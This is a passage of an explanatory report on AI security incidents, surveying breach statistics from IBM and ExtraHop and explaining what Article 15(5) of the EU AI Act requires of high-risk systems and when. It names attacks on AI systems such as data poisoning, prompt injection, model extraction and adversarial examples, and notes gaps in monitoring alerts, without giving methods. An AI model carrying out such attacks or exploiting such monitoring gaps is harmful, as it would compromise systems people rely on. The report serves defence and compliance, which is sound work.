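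The best-known figures on incidents come from the yearly data breach report by IBM, which sells security products and services. The Ponemon Institute does the research for the report. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of AI models or applications, and IBM (2026) put the share at more than 20%.

All 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had experienced a security incident, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so the finding doesn't mean that a fifth of all companies had such a breach. The rise could reflect more attacks, but companies also used more AI and may have got better at noticing breaches.

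Ordinary security failures seem to cause many AI incidents. Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* that in 2026, 92% of the organisations with an AI incident had inadequate access controls. In about one in five cases, the attacker got in through an interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. A detector for adversarial examples would do little to stop an intruder with a valid password.

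ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, surveyed more than 1,800 security and IT leaders at large organisations. Mitchell (2026), in *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk*, reports that 85% had experienced incidents, data exposures or near misses. The figure is much higher than IBM's partly because it includes near misses, a very broad category.

None of these figures is a count of attacks on models caught by a monitoring product. Microsoft says security teams are already investigating prompt injection attempts and unexpected data access, but gives no numbers. The clearest public cases of real attackers caught by monitoring are still the copying campaigns that Google and Anthropic reported, which those companies detected with their own systems.

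### What Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, to protect them against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

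The article doesn't name model extraction or prompt injection, though extraction might count as an attack on confidentiality, and an injected instruction as an input meant to cause a mistake. It sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require a provider to buy a monitoring product or run a SOC. "Where appropriate" leaves a lot to the provider's judgement, at least until technical standards or court cases narrow its meaning.

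Providers of many high-risk systems were due to meet the requirement from 2 August 2026, but the EU published a delay on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

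Annex III systems on the market before the new date are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore launch a credit-scoring model in 2027 and stay outside Article 15(5) as long as it makes no substantial change. A provider that must comply couldn't rely on Microsoft's listed alerts alone, because Article 15(5) names both poisoned training data and altered inputs to a classifier, and none of the alerts directly detects either.
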